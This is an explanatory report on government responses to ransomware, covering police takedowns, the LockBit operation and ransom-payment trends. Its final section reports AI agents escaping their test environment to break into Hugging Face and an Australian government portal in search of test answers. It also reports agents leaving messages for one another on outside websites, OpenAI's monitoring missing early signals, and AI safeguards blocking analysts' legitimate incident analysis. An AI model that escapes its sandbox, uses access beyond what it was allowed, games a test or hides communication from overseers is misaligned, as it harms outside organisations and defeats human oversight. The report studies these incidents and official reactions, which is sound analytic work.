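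The state's reach matters more. American companies could switch off some of the Colonial hackers' machines within a day. The United States also has a military hacking force, offers large rewards and has much influence over cryptocurrency exchanges. Ireland had very little of this. Britain had much more, but the LockBit takedown took a long time to prepare, and years of work to get inside one group do not simply give an agency access to another. Qilin was also far from the largest group in June 2024, so the NCA may have done little groundwork on it.

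Colonial's payment gave the FBI a bitcoin address to follow on the first day. The HSE and Synnovis refused to pay, so investigators had no ransom from either attack to trace or seize, although police could still follow payments from the groups' other victims.

The type of harm probably also played a part. When a pipeline stops, millions of drivers notice within days and expect the president to act. A hospital attack harms patients through thousands of separate cancelled tests and operations, and the worst harm may not become known until long afterwards. By the time the public learned that the Synnovis attack had contributed to a death, the emergency was over and Qilin had moved on to other victims.

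After the Change Healthcare attack, even the United States did less in public against the attackers than it had done against DarkSide. The three cases show that harm to patients is not enough to bring a concentrated response. They are too few to prove that governments take hospitals less seriously than fuel, and each has its own explanation. If there is a visibility threshold, it depends on which country is hit, how quickly the harm becomes obvious, and whether investigators already have access to the attackers' operations.

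### Hospital attacks in 2025 and 2026

The FBI received 460 reports of ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, more than for any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Critical manufacturing came second with 355. The FBI's annual reports had counted 249 attacks on health care in 2023 and 238 in 2024, so the number almost doubled in a year. The figures include clinics and other health businesses as well as hospitals, and some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but a rise this large makes it very unlikely that attacks fell.

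Figures for 2026 are patchier. Over four days in November, ransomware groups named hospitals in Malaysia, Vietnam and India on their leak sites, according to IntelFusions' *Three Asian hospitals and a navy supplier land on leak sites* (2026). The company had recorded only four hospitals in South and Southeast Asia in the previous eleven weeks. The numbers are too small to show a trend, and none of the hospitals had confirmed an attack. But LockBit named two of the three, nearly three years after police seized its servers and publicly humiliated its operators.

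Later that month a suspected ransomware attack hit the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest on the French Caribbean island. Doctors postponed surgery, cancelled chemotherapy sessions and suspended radiation therapy, according to *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026). The hospital ruled out paying a ransom. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, the national cybersecurity agency tried to find out how the attackers got in, and the health minister promised long-term funding for hospital security. Four days after the computers failed, nobody had publicly identified the attackers.

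## What happened to ransomware groups in general after government action

The groups described so far are a poor sample because they are famous. Police may have closed others with little publicity, and most groups never made the news. In 2024 Meurs and colleagues studied 134 groups, which had named 12,250 victims on leak sites by 4 March of that year. They found 29 public interventions against these groups. After these, some groups closed at once, but about as many kept going. Ransomware groups have since become smaller and more numerous. They claim record numbers of victims but together earn somewhat less than ransomware groups did in 2021.

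### Which groups drew a response

The researchers searched the web for each of five kinds of intervention against each of the 134 groups, and checked the results by interviewing police officers, prosecutors and security experts. Besides government actions, their list includes decryptors from security companies and a hack by Ukrainian activists. It leaves out any intervention that is still secret.

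The study used logistic regression to see which groups drew an intervention. This method estimates how one characteristic of a group affects its chances of intervention while holding the others fixed. A positive estimate means that groups with more victims of a given kind were more likely to draw an intervention. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

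| Number of victims | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| In total | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Large companies | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| In critical sectors | −0.26 | 0.224 |
| In the United States | −0.04 | 0.667 |

Groups were more likely to face action if they had many victims, especially many large ones, but having many victims in critical sectors did not make action more likely. This counts against the first link of the chain, in which a very visible attack draws the response, and suggests that authorities mostly go after the biggest ransomware operations. One police officer advised the researchers to leave out groups with fewer than about 20 victims, saying "the smaller groups are not that interesting."

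But a count of victims does not measure how shocking any one attack was. Colonial Pipeline would add one to DarkSide's total, the same as a small utility. It may not be in the data at all, because leak sites mostly name victims who refuse to pay and Colonial paid within a day. The label "critical" is also broad. It follows a European Union cybersecurity law and covers about half of the victims whose sector the researchers could classify. The regression therefore describes the routine choices of police forces and provides little evidence about how a president responds when an attack shuts down a pipeline.

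Countries with more victims tended to take part in more interventions, though the correlation was moderate (0.44). The United States took part in 20 of the 29 interventions. The response to a group seems to depend partly on whom it attacks, judging by the hospital attacks in Ireland and London.

### How often the groups stopped

Many interventions came too late to stop anything.

| State of the group | Interventions |
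|---|---|
| Had already stopped | 4 |
| Had already rebranded | 8 |
| Continued afterwards | 8 |
| Stopped afterwards | 7 |
| Rebranded afterwards | 2 |

Sanctions were the slowest government action, arriving on average 727 days after a group named its first victim. By then, the typical sanctioned group had been closed for more than seven months. Takedowns of leak sites came after 197 days on average, while the groups were still active.

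Of the 17 interventions left after excluding the 12 late ones, seven ended with the group stopping. Meurs and colleagues conclude that interventions have a significant effect, but their statistical test compares seven closures with a baseline of zero. Groups also close for their own reasons, and the paper cites an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020. A fairer test would compare the closure rate with that of similar-sized groups that faced no intervention over the same period.

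The seven closures involve fewer than seven groups. Egregor is counted twice, for an arrest and a takedown six days apart. Another appears to be DarkSide, whose operators may have closed it themselves. One closure is linked to a sanction, but by the paper's dates all five sanctions came after the target's last known victim. That leaves four groups that fairly clearly closed because the authorities acted against them: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. The evidence is very good for NetWalker and Hive, since each named its last victim on the day of the takedown. The eight cases of survival involve six groups, because Cl0p and LockBit each survived twice.

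Operations that combined several measures worked best. The authorities used them against five groups, three of which closed. The operations against those three all included an arrest, but so did the one against LockBit, which survived. Five of the seven closures followed an operation that included the takedown of a leak site. Nine of the 13 experts interviewed for the study had expected such takedowns to be mainly symbolic, which may have been too pessimistic.

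Hive and NetWalker closed, but some of their software may have stayed in use. Hive's operators sold their source code and servers, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024). A later group, Alpha, used software much like NetWalker's, though it named only 13 victims in the first four months of 2024.

The study found little rebranding after interventions, and the researchers take this as a sign that the crime did not simply move elsewhere. This is the weakest part of their case. Eight interventions came after the group had already rebranded, so operators may change names under growing pressure, before the police announce anything. The study also tracks the names of groups rather than the people in them, so it doesn't count an affiliate who leaves a closed group for a rival as displacement.

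### Did the survivors shrink?

According to the paper's summary, groups that continued typically had fewer victims afterwards, but a comparison of victims before and after nine interventions found no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.143). Some groups grew a great deal. Cl0p named 66 victims before Ukrainian police arrested six people linked to it in June 2021, and 464 afterwards.

The raw totals are misleading because they compare periods of different lengths. The "before" total covers a group's whole earlier life, while the "after" total ends on 4 March 2024, when the data stop. ALPHV's count drops from 687 victims before the FBI's raid to 64 after it, but the second figure covers only 11 weeks. Intel 471 compared equal periods of 75 days and found a fall from 89 victims to 63, or 29%.

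LockBit appears to have suffered an even steeper collapse, from 1,574 victims before the takedown of February 2024 to 19 after it. The study's table allows a better comparison. LockBit had named 902 victims by 15 June 2023, when American authorities arrested one of its affiliates, so it named 672 more between that arrest and the takedown:

1,574 − 902 = 672 victims in 36 weeks, or about 19 a week

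After the takedown, the group named 19 victims in the two weeks before the data end, or about 10 a week, which was roughly half its earlier rate. The size of the drop is uncertain because the leak site was offline for several of those days and many of the names the group later posted were old.

The only significant change the paper reports among surviving groups is that technology companies made up a smaller share of their victims. But its table seems to show that share rising in seven of the nine cases. The share of large companies did not change significantly.

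The 2024 figures support only the conclusion that some surviving groups shrank, at least for a while, and others grew. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reported a stronger claim, that groups which persist typically attack fewer and less prominent victims. Meurs's doctoral research may include better evidence for that claim.

### LockBit, a target because of its size

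LockBit carried out between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout*. It attacked perhaps 7,000 organisations in all. Intel 471 thought this number, more than any one attack, had made the group a police target. LockBit thus fits the pattern in the regression much better than it fits the idea of a visibility threshold.

During Operation Cronos, the police action against LockBit, the group's websites stopped working for about an hour on the evening of 19 February 2024 and came back with a notice from Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA). The next day, the police reused the design of LockBit's leak site, including the countdown clocks the group had used to threaten victims. When a clock ran out, visitors saw an announcement of an indictment or arrest, or an offer of decryption keys.

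The police also published pages from LockBit's internal control panel, which proved that they had access to much more than the public website. They had the chats between affiliates and victims, and a list of 193 affiliate accounts. Affiliates who tried to log in saw a personal message warning that the police might contact them.

LockBit's leader, known online as LockBitSupp, was badly placed to reassure them. Two major crime forums, XSS and Exploit, had recently banned him for his behaviour, and a criminal who sold access to networks had accused him of not paying. Trend Micro believed the LockBit brand had been stagnating since the previous year. Like REvil, LockBit already had other problems when the police acted against it.

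The police promised to reveal who LockBitSupp was, but at first they only hinted that he had been talking to them. The hint disappointed many criminals, but it still did some damage, because within an hour people on Telegram were calling LockBit an informer. LockBitSupp responded by doubling his reward for anyone who could identify him, to $20 million. On 7 May American prosecutors named him as Dmitry Khoroshev.

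By then LockBit had been back online for more than two months. LockBitSupp opened a new leak site on 24 February and listed the FBI as its first victim, but the listing contained only a long statement and no FBI data. He blamed the break-in on a flaw in a common web programming language. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw was more than six months old and the new site still used the same language.

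LockBit then tried to look busier than it was. Trend Micro examined 95 victims named on LockBit's new site and found that over two-thirds came from attacks before the takedown. Others had recently appeared on rival groups' sites, mostly ALPHV's. LockBit posted names in batches, as if one person were maintaining the list, and focused on victims in countries whose police had taken part in the operation. Trend Micro also saw a small campaign of new attacks in South Korea, but in one of them the hackers asked for only $2,800.

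Intel 471 counted 154 claimed victims on the site between the relaunch and 16 May 2024, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats, leaving at most 106, a fall of about 60%. This is better evidence of decline than the two weeks in Meurs and colleagues' data because it covers nearly three months and excludes known repeats.

Many affiliates probably moved to other groups. After the raid on ALPHV, two months before Operation Cronos, LockBit openly invited ALPHV's affiliates to join. It registered 20 new affiliates in December 2023, about twice the monthly average of the previous year and a half. After Operation Cronos, rivals invited LockBit's affiliates to join them, and a group called Medusa offered recruits between 70% and 90% of each ransom. RansomHub went from four victims in February to 16 in April, and Hunters International from 15 in March to 25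 in April. These gains suggest that the police displaced some of the crime as well as preventing some, though they don't prove that LockBit's affiliates were responsible for the increases.

LockBit remained active after its takedown. By 22 August 2026 the leak site for version five of its software carried 336 posts, according to RansomLook's *Lockbit5*. In June 2026 it named 26 victims in one week and 33 in the next, above its average before the takedown. Since early August it has named between four and ten a week, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). In the week LockBit named a family doctors' practice in the Netherlands, ransomware groups named seven Dutch organisations in total. None of the seven had confirmed a break-in, and LockBit has a history of inventing activity.

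Even if all the claims are true, LockBit accounts for a much smaller share of ransomware attacks than it once did. SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) put the worldwide total at 749 incidents in May. Four to ten victims a week would be between 2% and 6% of that. Operation Cronos ended LockBit's dominance, and the group has not regained it in two and a half years, but it still operates as a criminal business under the same name.

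### From big game to smaller victims

Groups can also respond to government pressure by choosing different victims. In February 2022 cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and Britain issued a joint advisory on the previous year's attacks. The FBI reported that after American authorities disrupted several groups in mid-2021, some hackers switched from "big game", meaning large or important organisations, to mid-sized victims to attract less scrutiny. Australian and British agencies, however, reported attacks on organisations of all sizes throughout the year.

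The advisory is some of the most direct evidence that visibility limits what ransomware groups try to do. But it is a judgement by agencies with an interest in showing that their pressure worked, and it describes only some of the hackers. Any retreat was temporary, since ransom payments reached a record in 2023 and Change Healthcare paid about $22 million in 2024.

More recent reports again describe a move towards smaller victims, but for a different reason. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis's annual report, quotes Corsin Camichel, founder of the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, who saw fewer large intrusions in 2025 and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies. He thought the hackers assumed that "smaller victims pay faster". Fadilpašić (2026), in *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever*, reported that the trend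 continued into the following summer.

Payment sizes don't clearly support this. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, and The Record attributed the rise to more groups concentrating on larger victims. Both accounts could be true if groups attack more small companies but fewer of those companies pay. In the third quarter of 2026 the median payment rose again while the average fell, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, thought criminals were demanding more from mid-sized companies while the largest ones had become less willing to pay millions.

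Meurs expects many groups to "fly under the radar by being smaller". He told Computer Weekly that they would still attack large companies, but more discreetly. If he is right, government pressure limits how large and well known groups become more than it limits the size of their victims.

### Payments since 2021

The two long series of figures on ransom payments are Chainalysis's, which covers the whole world, and FinCEN's, which covers the United States. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* gives Chainalysis's totals for the earlier years. FinCEN's figures are in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) and come from reports that banks and other financial firms must file. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimate of the share of victims who paid.

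| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Payments reported to FinCEN | Incidents reported to FinCEN | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | About $620 million | 1,206 | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | – | 28.8% |

FinCEN's series, unlike Chainalysis's, includes attempted payments, which may be why its 2022 total is higher than Chainalysis's worldwide figure. Chainalysis also raises its totals as it traces more payments. It first put 2024 at $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach or pass $900 million, so the apparent fall from 2024 to 2025 may disappear.

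In both series, payments fell in 2022, reached a record in 2023 and fell again in 2024. The 2024 drop is the best evidence that government action hurt the trade as a whole. FinCEN notes that it followed the operations against ALPHV and LockBit, the two highest earners in its data. Together they received about $648 million over three years, roughly 30% of all reported payments.

The number of incidents fell by only 2% in 2024, but total ransom payments fell by a third. The median payment fell by 11%, much less than the total, so ransomware groups lost income mainly because there were fewer very large payments. This is what one would expect if the most capable groups had been damaged and the rest had carried on.

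### More victims and more groups

The number of claimed victims, however, has risen. *Temporary disruption or long-term impact* (DeOrio, 2024) reports that groups named 984 new victims in the last quarter of 2021, then a record. Claims rose by half in 2025. Growth slowed in the first half of 2026, when groups claimed 4,641 attacks, 6% more than the 4,381 a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Bitdefender in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

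These claims probably exaggerate the growth in attacks. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* explains that groups may post more names because fewer victims pay. If leak sites named every victim who refused to pay and nobody else, a fall in the share who paid from 63.8% to 28.8% would raise the share named from 36.2% to 71.2%, nearly doubling the lists without any more attacks. Real leak sites don't follow this rule exactly, but the record of 2025 is still weak evidence that break-ins increased.

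The ransomware trade has become more fragmented. Some analysts tracked as many as 85 active extortion groups in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of the cases that Coveware handled. Independent hackers, whom Coveware calls "lone wolves", had as large a share as The Gentlemen, the leading group. Coveware's figures cover only its own clients, not the whole market, but the contrast with LockBit's position in 2023 is very large.

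Chainalysis credits government action with some of this fragmentation. Exit scams and internal quarrels also broke up large groups such as ALPHV and Conti, and cheap access to networks has made it easier for attackers to work alone. The police probably did not cause all of the fragmentation, but they removed or weakened several of the groups that used to dominate.

Fragmentation reduces how much the next intervention can disrupt. When one group carried out a quarter of all attacks, a single operation could disrupt that quarter, at least briefly. An equally successful operation against today's largest group would disrupt perhaps 6%. Smaller groups may also be less capable. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, ransomware with an encryption mistake that let some victims recover their files without paying.

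### The war, backups and the refusal to pay

The war in Ukraine is probably a better explanation for much of the fall in ransomware payments in 2022 than the campaign against REvil and other groups the year before. DeOrio found a steep drop in victims after the arrests of REvil affiliates in November 2021, but ransomware activity usually slows down around Orthodox Christmas, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February. Many ransomware criminals lived in the two countries, and some of them turned their skills against each other. IBM also lists fatigue from the war among the groups' difficulties. Police took little public action against ransomware during 2022, yet payments were far lower than in 2023, when police took down Hive and ALPHV.

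The FBI spent six months inside Hive's network before the takedown in January 2023, giving victims decryption keys, and estimated that this prevented $130 million in ransom payments. Duo's *Challenges Remain in Evaluating Ransomware Crackdowns* describes a larger estimate from Chainalysis, which traced $290.35 million in payments to all ransomware groups during those six months. That was $210.4 million less than the $500.7 million its model had predicted from the months before and after. But the estimate attributes the whole difference to the disruption of Hive, and most of those months fell in 2022, when the war in Ukraine was also disrupting the ransomware trade.

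Hive closed, but its affiliates soon moved to LockBit and ALPHV. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, saw a fairly large dip in attacks the month after the takedown, and then a recovery. He said it was often impossible to tell whether such a dip was real or the criminals were just taking a while to set up a new leak site. Ransom payments reached a record that same year.

Victims' growing refusal to pay may now matter more than any single takedown. Arete, a company that responds to attacks, attributes the refusals to better backups and software that catches intruders early. But in Meurs's Dutch data, only about five in 100 victims could restore their systems from backups, and he said the other 95 paid. His cases come from earlier years and a different group of victims, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to believe that backups alone caused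 such a steep fall in payments.

Many groups now steal data without locking any files, which also gives victims less reason to pay because they can keep working. Nearly 80% of such cases end without a ransom payment, according to Coveware. Paying doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In 2026 somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which specialises in this kind of theft, and exposed several victims who had paid to keep their break-ins quiet.

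Government action also contributes to victims' refusals to pay. Operation Cronos revealed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete, and regulators have made companies more wary of paying. These effects reach every ransomware group, including those no police force has investigated. They are harder to measure than the effects of a takedown but may last longer.

### Pressure on the whole trade

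Since 2025 governments have put more effort into disrupting the services that many ransomware groups share. In May 2025 police in several countries seized servers and arrested people behind the programs that hackers use to install other malware, as part of a continuing campaign called Operation Endgame. The United States sanctioned companies that rent servers to criminals, including Zservers, which had supplied LockBit. Camichel thinks targeting these services is now more useful than targeting individual groups, because affiliates care less about a group's name than about tools and access. Chainalysis found that the campaign had raised the criminals' costs but not drastically reduced the number of attacks.

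International cooperation has become less visible. In 2021 the United States launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which has grown to 76 countries and organisations. Its October 2026 summit in Singapore was the first to end without a joint statement, according to Pérez-Alonso's *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (2026).

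## The OpenAI intrusions of 2026: how governments reacted when the intruder was an AI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within two days of OpenAI admitting the models were its own, the White House was following the case and members of Congress had proposed two bills. The first known legal order came a month later, and the orders since then have demanded information rather than changes in how OpenAI works. An OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June, but the Australian government did not react until September, when it first learned of the intrusion.

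### Who noticed first

To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had given them a test and switched off some of their usual safeguards. They ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools and work through a long task without supervision. Once they had reached the internet, they identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and went looking for them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to TechSpot's summary of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks.

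The damage was modest. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. Nobody went without fuel or medical treatment, so the incident was far milder than the ransomware attacks that drew the strongest responses.

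Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, which lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored data a human thief could sell, which was one clue that it was an AI.

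The FBI probably knew of the break-in by 16 July, five days after it began. Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had called the bureau before OpenAI told the company about the source of the attack, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the bureau declined to comment.

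OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the hacker had taken any of its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Nine days after the attack started, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced it the next day.

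Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the discovery. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Two people told Reuters that the company understood what had happened only after reading Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them. The two accounts are largely compatible. OpenAI's own tool raised an alarm, but six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and OpenAI had to talk to Hugging Face to make sense of it.

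On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring had already detected agents from the same kind of test probing its research network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

No police force or intelligence agency is known to have worked out where the attack came from. Unlike ransomware criminals, who have to identify themselves to get paid, the agents were only after test answers and had no reason to say who they were. The source became known within days because the models' owner recognised its own traces and admitted to them. If the owner had kept quiet, Hugging Face and the FBI could have gone much longer without knowing.

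### What officials did

American reactions up to early December ranged from an unnamed official's remark to subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | White House | Said that the president's technology adviser was monitoring the incident | None |
| 23 July | Members of the House | Proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a bill on security audits | None unless passed |
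| 31 July | Two leaders of a House subcommittee | Asked OpenAI for a briefing | None |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to keep its records and stop certain tests | A warning of court sanctions if it destroyed evidence |
| 24 August | Alabama | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI | Compels an answer |
| September | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Sent questions with deadlines | None |
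| 1 October | California | Announced a subpoena to OpenAI | Compels an answer |
| Mid-October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compels an answer |
| 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena to OpenAI became public | Compels an answer |

The White House did very little in public. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received a briefing, and an official told reporters that he was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). After the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden himself threatened the hackers within a week.

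Congress moved faster but produced only proposals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model does something dangerous that its developer did not intend, and order the company to shut the model down if it puts human life or the economy at risk. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have met that standard. TechSpot reported that the act was still a proposal in mid-September. Six House members from both parties proposed a second bill that would have government-accredited auditors examine the security of the most powerful models.

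Before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner had already called for companies to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing, and he cited the break-in as proof that he was right. The Colonial attack in 2021 similarly gave new urgency to plans that officials already had.

The letter of 31 July came from the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were troubled that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also raised a problem that Hugging Face had described. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial AI models, safeguards meant to stop hackers blocked the work because the requests were full of real attack code. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on their own computers.

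In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide internal messages and explain its decisions. He accused the company of omitting important details from its technical report and giving outside investigators too little information, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent his own questions on 9 September, including whether changes to a newer model, Astra, would make its behaviour harder to monitor.

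Some of this interest had other causes. Hawley's letter also cited warnings from current and former Anthropic researchers that AI could kill everyone, which had spread widely that week. By then reporters had found that OpenAI agents had left messages for each other on a German wiki and more than ten other websites, including a school chemistry wiki and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. OpenAI treated this as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The September letters were therefore a response to two months of bad news, and it is hard to say how much interest the July break-in would have produced alone.

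### The subpoenas

State officials were the first to use compulsory powers. They began with a letter, led by Iowa and signed by 14 other states, to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general called OpenAI's conduct "unprecedented and alarming" and said it might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing.

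They also asked OpenAI to "cease and desist". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request was narrower than press coverage had suggested. It applied only to tests that push models to attempt advanced hacking, and only until OpenAI could show that it could run them safely. Two weeks earlier, on 20 July, OpenAI had blocked the test that led to the break-in, so the states were largely asking it to continue an existing pause.

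Alabama followed the states' letter with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's admission. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel and is based on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Six of its 16 requests are copied almost word for word from the letter. One request is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, which is hard to reconcile with Alabama's demand three weeks earlier that OpenAI protect whistleblowers.

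A law against deceiving consumers is an odd fit for this case because the injured party, Hugging Face, was not a consumer whom OpenAI had misled. Alabama would presumably have to argue that OpenAI had misrepresented how safe its products were. State lawyers were relying on existing statutes, none of which had been written for accidental intrusions by a company's software.

California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI because both had approved its conversion to a for-profit business in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a binding agreement with security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. His subpoena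 is part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported a similar order from Delaware a month later. If either state found that OpenAI had broken its promises, it might be able to demand changes without a new law.

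The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC's investigation is the broadest of the investigations and the only federal one known to use compulsory powers.

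Anthropic had disclosed in late July that its Claude model hacked three outside organisations during a safety test. The company had given the model internet access by mistake, according to Braddish in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. The states addressed their letter and subpoenas to OpenAI alone, although its models were known for attacking only one company. This is consistent with the idea that publicity influences officials. But the states may also have focused on OpenAI because its models had escaped from a closed environment, which is more alarming than a mistake by staff, and because California and Delaware had agreements with the company.

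Several states were also investigating OpenAI before July. They had subpoenaed it in June over the safety of its chatbot's users, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The Hugging Face attack redirected and enlarged that conflict at least as much as it started a new one.

### Few rules to enforce

One reason for the slow start is that OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to anyone. A California law on the most powerful AI models, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency office. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener,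 the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work is not finished.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, reach the same conclusion about similar laws in Illinois and New York, and note that no federal rule requires companies to report on models they use internally. Even if an incident were reportable, a company would have to file little more than a summary. They conclude that what the public knows about this incident depends on what companies choose to disclose.

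The federal government's scheme had a similar gap. In June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for officials to examine advanced models for up to a month before release, as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) noted. But the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the framework, which is voluntary, applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. Otherwise, a dangerous model could attack outsiders before officials had a chance to examine it.

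The official reaction is also hard to interpret because AI companies have no duty to report such incidents. By late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that their models had got out of a test, so officials could respond only to incidents at those two companies. KQED notes that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers does not show that they had no incidents.

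### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Because the portal was a government system, the intrusion might be expected to provoke a sharper response than an attack on a private company.

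The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials therefore did not react for at least ten weeks. The government was still unaware of the breach in late July, when OpenAI was already reviewing what its models had done elsewhere and promised to notify the owners of any services they had entered.

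Once the government knew about the breach, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning a crackdown on AI. The strength of this reaction suggests that an intrusion by an AI can alarm a government even when it does little damage. Like the early American response, though, the Australian response consisted of condemnation and plans.

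OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems twice within a month. The victim of the July attack noticed it and told the public, and American politicians proposed new laws within a week. In the Australian case, the victim apparently noticed nothing, and the political response began three months late. That delay is good evidence that official attention follows disclosure. It also shows how easily an AI's intrusion can go unnoticed, since most of the defences that exposed the July attack belonged to Hugging Face, a technology company with AI tools monitoring its network.

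### An intruder with an owner

Hugging Face closed the holes in its own systems, and OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that everything running on the prototype and related models was shut down. Two days later it ended all further training and use of the prototype. It also locked the models' files in restricted storage. Governments sent their requests to OpenAI in San Francisco, without needing police to find a server or military hackers to break into one.

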